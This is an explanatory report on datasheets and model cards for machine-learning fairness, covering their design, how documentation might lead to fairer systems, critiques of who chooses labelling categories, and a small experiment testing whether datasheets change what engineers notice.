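# Datasheets and Model Cards for Fairness: Why Machine-Learning Teams Do or Do Not Use Them

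## What are datasheets and model cards, and what do they ask?

Datasheets and model cards are structured documents that accompany machine-learning systems. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data, and which uses they advise against. A model card explains what a trained model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it falls short. Researchers proposed both in 2018, largely because commercial systems had turned out to work well for some people and badly for others, and people buying or reusing those systems could not find this out beforehand.

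### How a model comes to fail one group more than another

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. To build one that recognises smiles, developers collect photographs of faces, have people label each one as smiling or not smiling, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The labelled photographs are the training dataset. The developers then test the model on other photographs, the evaluation dataset, to estimate how often it will be wrong.

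So the choice of examples matters. If nearly all the faces are young, the model may do poorly on old ones. A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions learns to repeat any prejudice in them. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes this as using past answers to forecast the future, which goes wrong when those answers are biased, often unintentionally.

"Bias" needs a definition, since statisticians and engineers use the word for other things. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, reserve it for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A random error does not count, and neither does a systematic difference with no unfair result. They distinguish three origins:

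- Pre-existing bias comes from society by way of the data. One program for judging the tone of text scored reviews of Mexican restaurants below reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" had kept bad company in the text from which the program learned its vocabulary.
- Technical bias comes from a seemingly neutral engineering choice, such as the order in which a program processes its data.
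- Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting or with a population for which nobody designed it. Speech recognisers, for instance, work better for speakers who resemble the speakers in the training data.

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a test set holds 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people, and a face detector misses 18 of the lighter faces and 32 of the darker ones. Its overall error rate is 5 percent, but the rate is 2 percent for lighter-skinned people and 32 percent for darker-skinned people. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's error rates separately for each group of people, and for combinations of groups, instead of one average.

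Model cards ask for results on combinations of groups because checking one category at a time can miss discrimination. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) takes an example from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid was part of a failed lawsuit which claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so counting by sex alone or by race alone would not reveal the problem. Researchers call an analysis that combines the categories intersectional.

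### Where the two proposals came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), first posted as a draft on 23 March 2018, proposed documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components. Even the simplest electronic component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage. Machine learning had no such custom for datasets, although people were training models for hiring, policing and finance on data that others had collected for other purposes. A datasheet was meant to make dataset creators think about what they were making and to tell dataset consumers enough to decide whether the data suited their task.

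The authors spent about two years revising the questions. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of faces in news photographs and one of film reviews, and tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. They also split up a section on legal and ethical considerations and placed its questions with the stages of work they concerned, because product teams were more likely to answer them there. After lawyers reviewed the text, the authors replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts.

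Model cards followed in October 2018, proposed by a group mostly at Google that included Timnit Gebru, the lead author of the datasheets paper. Mitchell and colleagues start with Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and others then measured how much worse such systems did on darker-skinned women. These errors were discovered only after the products were in use. Other industries had also been late to discover such differences. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. Since 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results to be reported by age, race and gender. A model card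 was meant to report a machine-learning model's results by group in a similar way, in one or two pages.

### The seven parts of a datasheet

The final version has fifty questions, plus an invitation to add comments at the end of each part. The parts follow the stages of a dataset's life, and creators should read most of the questions before starting the work they cover, while they can still change how they do it.

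*Motivation* is short: for what purpose did someone create the dataset, who were they, and who paid?

*Composition* is the longest part, with fifteen questions. Creators state what each item in the dataset is (a photograph, a review, a patient), how many there are, what is missing, what errors they know of, and whether the items are a representative sample of something larger. Three questions apply only to data about people, which here includes any text that a person wrote. One is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" A creator who answers yes should explain how these groups are identified and give each group's share of the dataset.

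The trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, shows how useful an answer can be. The collection came out in 2007 without any breakdown by group. The datasheet repeats later researchers' findings that 77.5 percent of the people are male, 83.5 percent are white, and fewer than 2 percent are aged 20 or under. Given these figures, a high score on this dataset is weak evidence of how well a system works on Black women or children.

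The questions under *Collection process* cover how the creators obtained the data, who collected it and what they were paid, and how the creators drew the sample. If the data concern people, further questions cover whether those people were notified, whether they consented and could later withdraw consent, and whether anyone studied the likely effect on them. The three questions under *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* matter because dataset consumers need to know what the creators removed or altered and whether the raw version still exists.

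The *Uses* section contains the most explicit fairness question of the fifty. It asks whether a consumer needs to know anything "to avoid uses that could result in unfair treatment of individuals or groups", such as stereotyping or poor quality of service, and what the consumer could do to reduce the harm. The next question is blunter: "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

*Distribution* covers licences, dates and export controls. *Maintenance* covers who looks after the dataset, how they will announce corrections, and how long they may keep data about people.

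The datasheet questions relevant to fairness are mainly in the composition and uses sections, with those about consent and impact on people in the collection section. They are a small share of the total. Only one question uses the word "unfair", and a dataset's creator could answer about forty of the fifty questions in detail without writing anything about how the data represent different groups.

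### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues put fairness much nearer the centre.

| Part | What the authors fill in | Fairness content |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Slight: a line for any fairness constraints in training |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Some: warns against use on the wrong population |
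| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance | Central: names the groups |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Central: fixes what counts as equal performance |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Some: limits which groups the results can cover |
| Training data | The same for the training set, where possible | Some: at least the distribution over groups |
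| Quantitative analyses | Results by factor and by combination of factors | Central: the disaggregated evaluation itself |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible victims, mitigations | Direct, in prose |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further work | Direct, in prose |

The factors section of a model card lists the factors that could plausibly affect performance, then the ones actually reported, and explains any difference between the two lists. The paper's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, names gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting as relevant. It reports only gender and age, because the public dataset had no labels for the others. Readers can therefore see that nobody tested the model by skin type, which a table of good results alone would not show.

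Under metrics, authors choose among several kinds of error. For the smile detector they are:

- the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that the model calls smiling;
- the false negative rate, the share of smiling faces that it calls unsmiling;
- the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

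Which error rate matters most depends on a person's relation to the system. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about false negatives, the suspects they miss, while the people being watched care about false positives. The choice of error rate also determines which definition of fairness is used. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates across groups, and equality of odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend listing all the measures and stating which ones the developers prioritized.

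The smile detector shows why one measure is not enough. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, which means that many of the older men it labeled as smiling were not. Its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole, so it also missed many men who were smiling. The paper concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, but that it might be unwise to use it on a diverse public.

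A second sample card covers a model from the technology company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The testers swapped different identity terms into otherwise identical sentences. The first version of the model did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The developers worked on the problem, and by the fifth version performance was much more even. The team had learned of the fault from users, and the authors suggest that a routine card might have exposed it sooner.

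The sample cards are weak on training data. Under the template, authors may withhold details that are proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, but they should still give the basic distribution over groups. Neither sample does. The smile card only names a dataset, while the toxicity card describes the data as proprietary and adds a sentence on where the comments came from. It would be odd to expect more detail from a hurried product team than the format's inventors provided.

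### The wider family

Several groups proposed similar documentation in the same year. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech, which describe the speakers and the people who labelled their words by age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. The long form is for the paper that introduces the dataset, and a summary of 60 to 100 words is for every later paper that uses it. The dataset nutrition label of Holland and colleagues imitates the nutrition panel on American food packaging. Their prototype has seven modules, and ideally software can generate some of them, such as the basic statistics, without a human author.

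Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) presented IBM's FactSheet in *FactSheets*. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine many models, and reports performance by categories such as age, place or gender. They wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, but argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, since they may choose flattering ones.

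By the end of 2019, the templates ranged from one page to more than ten. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019), an attempt by the non-profit Partnership on AI to merge them into common guidance, found no consensus on which practices worked best. New templates have kept appearing. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes Google's data cards, developed with twelve teams at the company. They summarise 31 aspects of a dataset for several kinds of reader, including reviewers who will never handle the data. Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models and datasets, uses the similar name "dataset card" for a dataset's README, its introductory page. In March 2026, *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposed prompt cards, which document the instructions and data that developers feed to a language model.

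System cards have moved furthest from the original purpose. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed them at Meta, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, as overviews of the parts of a machine-learning system and how they interact. The name now usually refers to the long report that an AI company publishes with a new model, mostly about capability and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers the model's abilities, safeguards, honesty, alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) and welfare. Fairness has a modest place in such reports, even though they can be very long. A 2026 system card from Anthropic gives about six pages to "bias and integrity", a section that also covers political even-handedness and election integrity. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 review of another Anthropic card, gives that card's length as 319 pages.

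### What the authors did not claim

Both templates are meant to be adapted, rather than treated as standards that teams either meet or fail. Gebru and colleagues write that their questions "are not intended to be prescriptive". They expect datasheets to vary with the field and the organisation's existing way of working, and they want creators to skip questions that do not apply. Some questions suit an academic releasing data publicly better than a product team with an internal dataset. However, they reject automating the answers, because creators do not reflect when software fills them in.

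Gebru and colleagues also did not promise that a datasheet would remove bias. Dataset creators cannot foresee every use of their data. Finding a disparity often takes demographic labels that they do not have, sometimes because collecting them would intrude on people's privacy. Creating a datasheet also takes time, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that organisations would have to change their workflows and incentives to make room for it.

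Mitchell and colleagues said that the nine parts of their model card were neither complete nor exhaustive, and that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they wanted cards used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

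One stated purpose of model cards was to let buyers compare models, but this flexibility makes comparison hard because each team can pick its own groups and measures. Pushkarna and colleagues later made consistency the first objective of data cards for that reason. Optional questions also make blanks ambiguous. A blank under "subpopulations" may mean that the question did not apply, that the team never looked, or that it looked and chose not to tell. Readers in the Google studies said that such "known unknowns" mattered to their decisions as much as the known facts did.

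### Three meanings of "adoption"

With templates this loose, the statement that a company has adopted model cards could mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, adoption means that someone has published a file with the right headings, regardless of what is written under them. Gebru and colleagues are counting this kind of adoption when they report that academics had released datasets with datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun internal pilots.

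A more demanding meaning is that the document contains substantive information about fairness. For the smile detector, that would be the error rates for older men, or a statement that nobody tested by skin type. A sentence saying that the developers take bias seriously would not qualify.

In the most demanding sense of "use", someone acts on the document. A developer might see the figure for older men and add more photographs of them to the training data. A buyer might see it and choose another model, or use this one only for photo albums. A company can have a card for every model without reporting results by group in any of them, or publish careful results by group that no customer opens.

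## How is writing a document supposed to make a system fairer?

Documentation can make a system fairer only if it leads the people who write or read it to do something they would not otherwise have done. Writing a model card does not change the model, so a smile detector that misses more smiling men than smiling women will still do so after someone records the disparity.

The designers of these documents have much the same aims but disagree about how a document serves them. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation. Some authors expected dataset creators to reflect on their own decisions. Others wanted dataset consumers to be able to scrutinise data quickly. A further group wanted to repair the messy record-keeping around datasets, such as files that circulate in several versions with nothing to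 tell them apart. Tidier records probably help fairness only by making reflection and scrutiny easier. But many of the authors also promised accountability, which brings in people outside the company. That gives three routes from a document to a fairer system:

- The author notices a problem while writing and changes the dataset or the model.
- A reader rejects the model, or limits its use, because of something in the document.
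- An outsider, such as a regulator, a journalist or a person whom the system has treated badly, uses the document to hold the maker to account.

Gebru and colleagues treated outsiders as a secondary audience, mentioning that policymakers, consumer advocates and people whose data is included might also benefit. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies".

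### A model with a 5 percent error rate

Suppose a company sells a speech recogniser for telephone help lines and tests it on 10,000 calls.

| Callers | Calls | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Native speakers | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Second-language speakers | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

A card with only the top row would be accurate, but nobody could work out the other two rows from it.

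The 14 percent figure can help a second-language caller only if five conditions all hold. Someone must measure it, which takes test calls labelled by the speaker's background, and someone must write it down. A person with a decision to make must then read it, understand it, and be able to act on it. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

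### The author changes something

An engineer filling in the card sees the heading for results by group and realises that nobody has split up the test calls. She splits them, finds the 14 percent, and collects more recordings of second-language speakers. This could work even if nobody else ever opened the card, because the engineer who fills it in also acts on what she finds. But if she fills it in a week after launch, she will find the same figure when it is much harder to do anything about it.

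She also has to recognise the figure as a problem, or know to look for it. Winecoff and Bogen's *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviews research for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy organisation. It reports that practitioners often misunderstand how bias can arise in their work and so write, wrongly, that it is not a concern. For example, an engineer who thinks of bias as prejudice may assume that a speech recogniser cannot be biased because it has no opinions about accents.

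Then she needs permission to fix it. Suppose the new recordings would cut the error rate for second-language speakers from 14 to 8 percent, lowering the overall rate from 5 to 4.4 percent. The team could reach the same overall rate by cutting the rate for native speakers from 4 to about 3.3 percent, with no improvement for second-language speakers. A manager who tracks only the overall rate cannot tell these two improvements apart and may well choose the cheaper one.

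### A reader chooses differently

A housing office wants the recogniser for its own help line, where half the callers are second-language speakers. If its callers resemble those in the test, the office should expect errors on 9 percent of calls, nearly twice the advertised rate. At an office where 80 percent of callers are second-language speakers, the rate would be 12 percent. Either office could look for another product or route some calls to human staff. To calculate its expected error rate, an office needs the rates for both groups and some idea of who its callers are.

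Sellers are more willing to document what a model is for than where it fails. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that nearly all the cards it examined listed intended uses, but fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses, and none covered trade-offs such as the one between accuracy and fairness.

Even a complete card may not be read closely. Winecoff and Bogen found that many practitioners skim a document and then talk to the people who built the system. The document still helps by showing them what to ask. But when the model comes from another company, the buyer usually cannot reach its engineers to ask about what the document leaves out.

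Comparing products is harder still with generative models, which produce text or images, because results depend heavily on the tester's prompts. If one supplier reports a 14 percent error rate for a group and another reports 9 percent, the second may have asked easier questions. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that fairness failures in generative models are a problem of evaluation, classifies fairness reporting in model cards as "encouraged but general". It proposes separate "Fairness Cards", on which testers would disclose what kinds of prompts they used, how much results varied between runs, and how often the model refused to answer.

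The buyer also needs an alternative. If the office has already signed a five-year contract, or every rival supplier publishes only the top row, knowing about the 14 percent changes little.

### An outsider demands an answer

A journalist who finds the 14 percent figure can ask why the company sold the recogniser to help lines without a warning, so the company may prefer to leave the figure out. Winecoff and Bogen think it plausible that practitioners fear legal or public-relations trouble if a written account of possible harms reaches outsiders. A company can also write frankly for its staff and publish a more guarded version. Winecoff and Bogen note that published documents do not always include the most relevant details from the internal ones.

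The outsider must also be able to trust the figure. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. As a partial remedy for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues say developers should include publicly available test data so that third parties can repeat the test.

However, some facts can come only from documents. An auditor can measure error rates by running the recogniser, but Winecoff and Bogen point out that analysing a system cannot show how well a company governed its development. A dated internal card could show that the team knew about the 14 percent in March and launched in June, which no test could reveal.

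To use the model card herself, the caller would first have to find out which speech recogniser the help line uses, which she probably cannot do. She would then have to find the recogniser's card, connect her bad call with a row in a table, and have some law or complaints procedure to appeal to.

### When the groups get small

The 14 percent figure rests on 1,000 calls, but intersectional results rest on far fewer. If the company splits its second-language callers by two sexes, four age bands and three regions of origin, it gets 24 subgroups with about 42 callers in each. Suppose the recogniser makes 4 errors among the 40 people in one subgroup. That 10 percent error rate looks better than the rate for second-language speakers as a whole and worse than the rate for native speakers, but 40 people are too few to make either comparison reliable.

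A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For an observed rate p among n cases, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 40, the centre is 0.135 and the half-width 0.095, so the interval runs from roughly 4 to 23 percent. The recogniser may serve this subgroup about as well as it serves native speakers, or much worse than it serves other second-language speakers. By the same formula, the interval for 140 errors in 1,000 calls is about 12 to 16 percent, so the gap between the two large groups is real. The company would need ten times as many callers from the subgroup to narrow its interval to between 7 and 13 percent.

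More rows also mean more false alarms. Among 24 such intervals, about one will miss the true rate by chance. Mitchell and colleagues consider confidence intervals especially important for results broken down by combinations of factors. But a wide interval is not evidence of fairness. A company that reports "no significant difference" based on 40 callers probably needs more callers to tell whether there is one.

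### The smile detector's figures

The sample card for the smile detector does include 95 percent intervals. Mitchell and colleagues calculated them by bootstrap resampling, which means they drew many random samples from the test results and looked at how much the error rates varied. They set the decision threshold at 0.5, so the model classifies a face as smiling if the score is above 0.5, and all four error rates at this threshold lie between 4 and 14 percent. The card gives the rates for separate groups only as charts, so a buyer who wanted to repeat the housing office's calculation would have to read the values off an axis.

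The high false discovery rate for older men could mean that the model is less accurate on their faces, that they smile less in photographs, or both. Suppose a detector labels 8 percent of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 8 percent of smiling ones in every group. In a group where half the faces are smiling, 8 percent of its "smiling" labels are wrong. In a group where only 30 percent are smiling, 17 percent are wrong, although the detector is equally accurate on both groups' faces. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests further training on images of older men, which makes most sense if the model is less accurate on their faces. The card makes the figure harder to interpret by wrongly defining the false discovery rate as a fraction of the negative predictions instead of the positive ones.

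Annotators assigned the groups by looking at each celebrity's photograph and judging whether the person was male or not and young or old. The paper acknowledges that two gender categories are too few.

### Who decided on the labels?

A table that reports results by group depends on someone's choice of groups. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) object that the standard templates record properties of the data but hide who had the power to decide them. They did fieldwork at two companies that collect and label images for clients, and interviewed thirty people in the industry. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed young people from slums. The other, in Sofia, worked with refugees from the Middle East and paid them per picture or label.

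The Sofia company had an order from a Western European maker of identity-checking systems for photographs of people of five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The Sofia company's founder thought it "very debatable" whether these categories could classify the people of the world, but nobody negotiated. The client wrote the instructions, project managers passed them on, and workers went out to find faces that fitted the categories.

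A datasheet for this dataset could accurately list the five groups and the share of each without disclosing that a client had set the categories to suit a product, or that the supplier had doubts. The categories would carry over into later fairness tests. If a system worked well on East Asian faces and badly on South Asian ones, a single row for "Asian" would average the two results, just as the 5 percent figure averaged native and second-language speakers.

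A template can include questions about this. Datasheets already cover who collected the data and what they were paid, and it would be easy to add "Who chose these categories, and did anyone disagree?" Such questions are rare, though. Of the six documentation formats that Miceli and colleagues compared, one covered workplace hierarchies and one covered the reasons for the labelling categories.

Miceli and colleagues consider the existing questions necessary but not sufficient. People tend to take the hierarchy they work in for granted, so someone who does "what the client ordered" may not see a decision to document. They propose reflexivity, in which everyone in the production chain, including labellers and clients, examines together the assumptions and power relations behind the work. They warn that legally requiring documents could produce paperwork without this reflection.

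Their fieldwork also shows why honest answers may be hard to get. Clients treated details of their projects as confidential. When the researchers asked an intern at the Sofia company what might make it document its work more openly, she replied, "If the customer demands it," but she had never heard of a customer who did. At the Buenos Aires company, staff recorded which worker was responsible for each mistake, so documentation also served as surveillance. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out a more practical problem with asking about pay, since whoever fills in the form may not have access to personnel records.

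The critics still support documentation. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) argued that unequal power shapes labels as well as working conditions, and recommended documenting it. Miceli, Yang and colleagues then worked with data workers in Bulgaria and Argentina for two and a half years to design documentation that different organisations could use in their own ways while its core content stayed the same. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022) draws on 33 interviews and five design workshops from that work. The disagreement is thus mainly over which questions to ask and who should answer them. Better questions would get more of the truth written down, but recording an objection still gives a labeller no say over the client's categories.

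### Theories and evidence

Winecoff and Bogen compared 37 proposed documentation frameworks with 22 empirical papers, some of which also proposed a framework. They found four "theories of change", or accounts of how documentation might do good. Documentation could inform the people who build on a system, help teams talk to each other about risks, prompt ethical reflection, or improve development and governance in general. The last category is broad, including saving teams from repeating each other's work, training new staff, and giving auditors something to check.

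Most proposers had done little to test their frameworks. By Winecoff and Bogen's classification, 26 of the 37 frameworks had only a feasibility analysis, meaning someone had filled in the template for a real or hypothetical system. The original papers on datasheets and model cards are both among these 26. Another four frameworks had no evaluation. A completed template shows that people can fill it in, but it is no evidence that anyone then builds or chooses a fairer model.

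They conclude that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance is limited. Most of the empirical findings come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a team that keeps up its documentation for a year ends up with better models. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found a similar gap in their review. In their initial proposals, designers had not shown that tools for reflection made users reflect more, or that tools for scrutiny helped consumers analyse datasets better. The two reviews cover many of the same publications, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

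The empirical work covers obstacles in much more detail. Winecoff and Bogen group them under poor incentives and resources, barriers between teams, limits on practitioners' power to act on ethical concerns, and documentation that fits badly with everyday tools. These correspond fairly well to the steps between writing a document and making a system fairer. People without time do not write the documentation, people in another department do not read or understand it, and an engineer with no control over the schedule cannot act on it.

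Researchers have often seen individual steps between writing a document and making a system fairer fail, but they have rarely followed the whole process from start to finish. This may make documentation look less effective than it is, especially in how it affects the people who write it. An engineer who fixes a dataset while writing its datasheet, without recording the change, leaves little evidence for researchers to find later.

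### Who is meant to read it?

Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a one- or two-page document, from model developers to policymakers to the people a model affects. Winecoff and Bogen doubt that one format can serve them all, and warn that it may not serve any adequately. In one study they cite, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not correctly identify what the model was for. When another group designed a template for healthcare data, machine-learning specialists cared most about the dataset's composition, while healthcare experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the data had been collected.

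So far, these documents mostly reach professionals. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products with it, and 56 policymakers. Only 32 percent of users knew of model cards, compared with 76 percent of builders and 70 percent of policymakers. The researchers recruited users mainly through an online research platform, so awareness among the general public may well be lower. Users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders who knew of them gave a rating of 80.

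The information people want also depends on the decision they are making. When Smith and colleagues described a low-stakes task, 12 percent of users counted limits on the system's appropriate use among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 44 percent for a health question. When the task was to choose between AI models, the share of builders who picked at least one item such as independent audits, training-data information or public documentation rose from 56 to 77 percent.

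In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make a similar argument from their experience with corporate sustainability reports. Investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions, so no single report will satisfy them all. Both writers have an interest in the subject, because Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope has the Partnership as a client. They borrow a useful test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's main users. For the housing office, the 14 percent error rate is material but the recogniser's internal design is not.

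Winecoff and Bogen point out that separate documents for each audience take longer to maintain and leave readers unsure which one to trust. A company could reduce these problems by keeping one full record of its tests and giving each audience extracts from it. The housing office would get two error rates and a warning, and an auditor would get the test recordings.

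## Does a document change what engineers notice and do?

To find out whether a datasheet affects its readers, researchers need to give it to some engineers, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do, but hardly anyone has done this. The most direct test is a small experiment from July 2020, reported in Boyd's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with training data, finding them through a machine-learning meetup, online forums and referrals. They had three and a half years' experience on average, and eight were students.

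### The jewellery-store experiment

Each engineer received a brief from a fictional national chain of jewellery stores that wanted a model to detect faces on its security cameras, and later one to recognise repeat offenders and pick out suspicious behaviour. The brief came with 171 photographs. Boyd described them as a random sample of a larger dataset, but she had chosen them to be unbalanced, with 71 percent showing men and 89 percent showing people who appeared to be white. The task raised other problems, including the privacy of shoppers and the possibility of punishing people for crimes they had not committed.

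Boyd randomly assigned eleven of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. She wrote it by adapting the documentation of a real face dataset and adding some invented details. The datasheet said that the photographs reflected the users of the website they came from, who were heavily male and white, and that the people pictured might not have agreed to publication.

The engineers worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers, thinking aloud, and then Boyd interviewed them. She began with neutral questions about their plans and asked about ethical or legal issues only at the end, so she could tell who had raised a problem unprompted.

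| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the eleven engineers given the datasheet read at least some of it without encouragement, though Boyd had worried that nobody would open it. Three of the ten exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, then came back when they had questions about the data. The engineer who never read it was also the only one of the 23 in the study who named no ethical issue, even when asked.

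Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two were reacting to the answer about consent. The other two were reading about where the photographs came from and how the creators had sampled them, and one of them reasoned that the dataset would share the website's demographics. Bender and Friedman had hoped for this kind of inference when they argued that plain facts about a dataset would let readers work out its likely effects.

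Looking at the photographs was not always enough for engineers to notice a problem. One engineer without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on biased face recognition within the first 90 seconds, but then opened the images and judged them "almost uniformly distributed".

### Two engineers with the same datasheet

The engineer Boyd calls Participant 3 spent over nine minutes on the ethical side of the task, longer than anyone else. Participant 3 was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed at all, taking it as a sign that someone had already aired the concerns. The section on licences was also reassuring, although Participant 3 remarked that legal permission might not settle the moral question. Participant 3 still asked why the creators had deleted some images, and whether they had used an existing face detector to find the photographs, in which case the dataset might contain only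 faces that software already recognised easily. Participant 3 also pointed out that GitHub, the site hosting the data, keeps old versions, so a person who asked for an embarrassing photograph to be removed would still be in the earlier ones.

Participant 11 read the whole datasheet in order and at first joked about how little of it mattered, repeating "don't care" at the sections on confidentiality and on identifying people. Then they reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and saw that the answer was no. Participant 11 said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to wonder whether to use these faces at all.

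The creator's honest "no" prompted that reaction, and a blank answer might not have. The episode also shows that the count of seven participants who noticed an ethical issue is rough. Participant 11 had called face detection "fun and scary" within the first minute, and Boyd counted "scary" as noticing an ethical issue, so that remark alone would have put Participant 11 among the seven.

### How much can 23 people show?

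The difference between seven of 11 engineers (64 percent) and four of 12 (33 percent) raising an issue unprompted is not statistically significant, though it looks large. If the datasheet had no effect, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 22 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts (two-sided p ≈ 0.22). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent.

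A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of having no datasheet to 59 points in favour of having one. If the true rates were 64 and 33 percent, an experiment would need 40 to 50 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The evidence on fairness is even weaker. Five engineers with a datasheet mentioned biased training data unprompted, compared with four without one (p ≈ 0.68). Part of the overall difference therefore came from other concerns, such as consent.

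Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues more often and earlier, meaning during the working session rather than in the interview. She did not compare the groups minute by minute because she found it hard to say exactly when someone had noticed something. The recordings are more persuasive than the count because they show engineers reading a particular answer and then objecting to it. However, she analysed the recordings herself and could see on the screen who had a datasheet.

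The sessions also took place during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were prominent in the news. This could have made engineers in both groups more alert to bias and so reduced the datasheet's effect.

All twelve engineers without a datasheet could name an ethical issue when interviewed, three of them before Boyd had mentioned ethics, so they had the knowledge they needed. Boyd suggests that the datasheet may simply have signalled that such issues were part of the job. If she is right, a manager could get some of the benefit by occasionally asking engineers whether they see a problem, although she did not test this separately.

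The experiment provides less evidence about what engineers do next, because nobody trained a model. Four people considered finding a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. By Fisher's test, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. But this was one of many differences Boyd could have picked out after seeing the results, and an engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

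Engineers who recognised that the data were skewed disagreed about what to do. Some wanted equal numbers from every group, others wanted the data to match the stores' customers, and two wanted whatever mix would give each group similar accuracy. One engineer without a datasheet planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people automatically. Participant 11 had the same idea but dropped it, reasoning that facial features differ as well as skin colour.

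Most importantly, Boyd tested a complete, candid datasheet whose author wanted readers to find the problems. Her result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what datasheets can do than to an estimate of what real teams' datasheets achieve.

### What readers get from a model card

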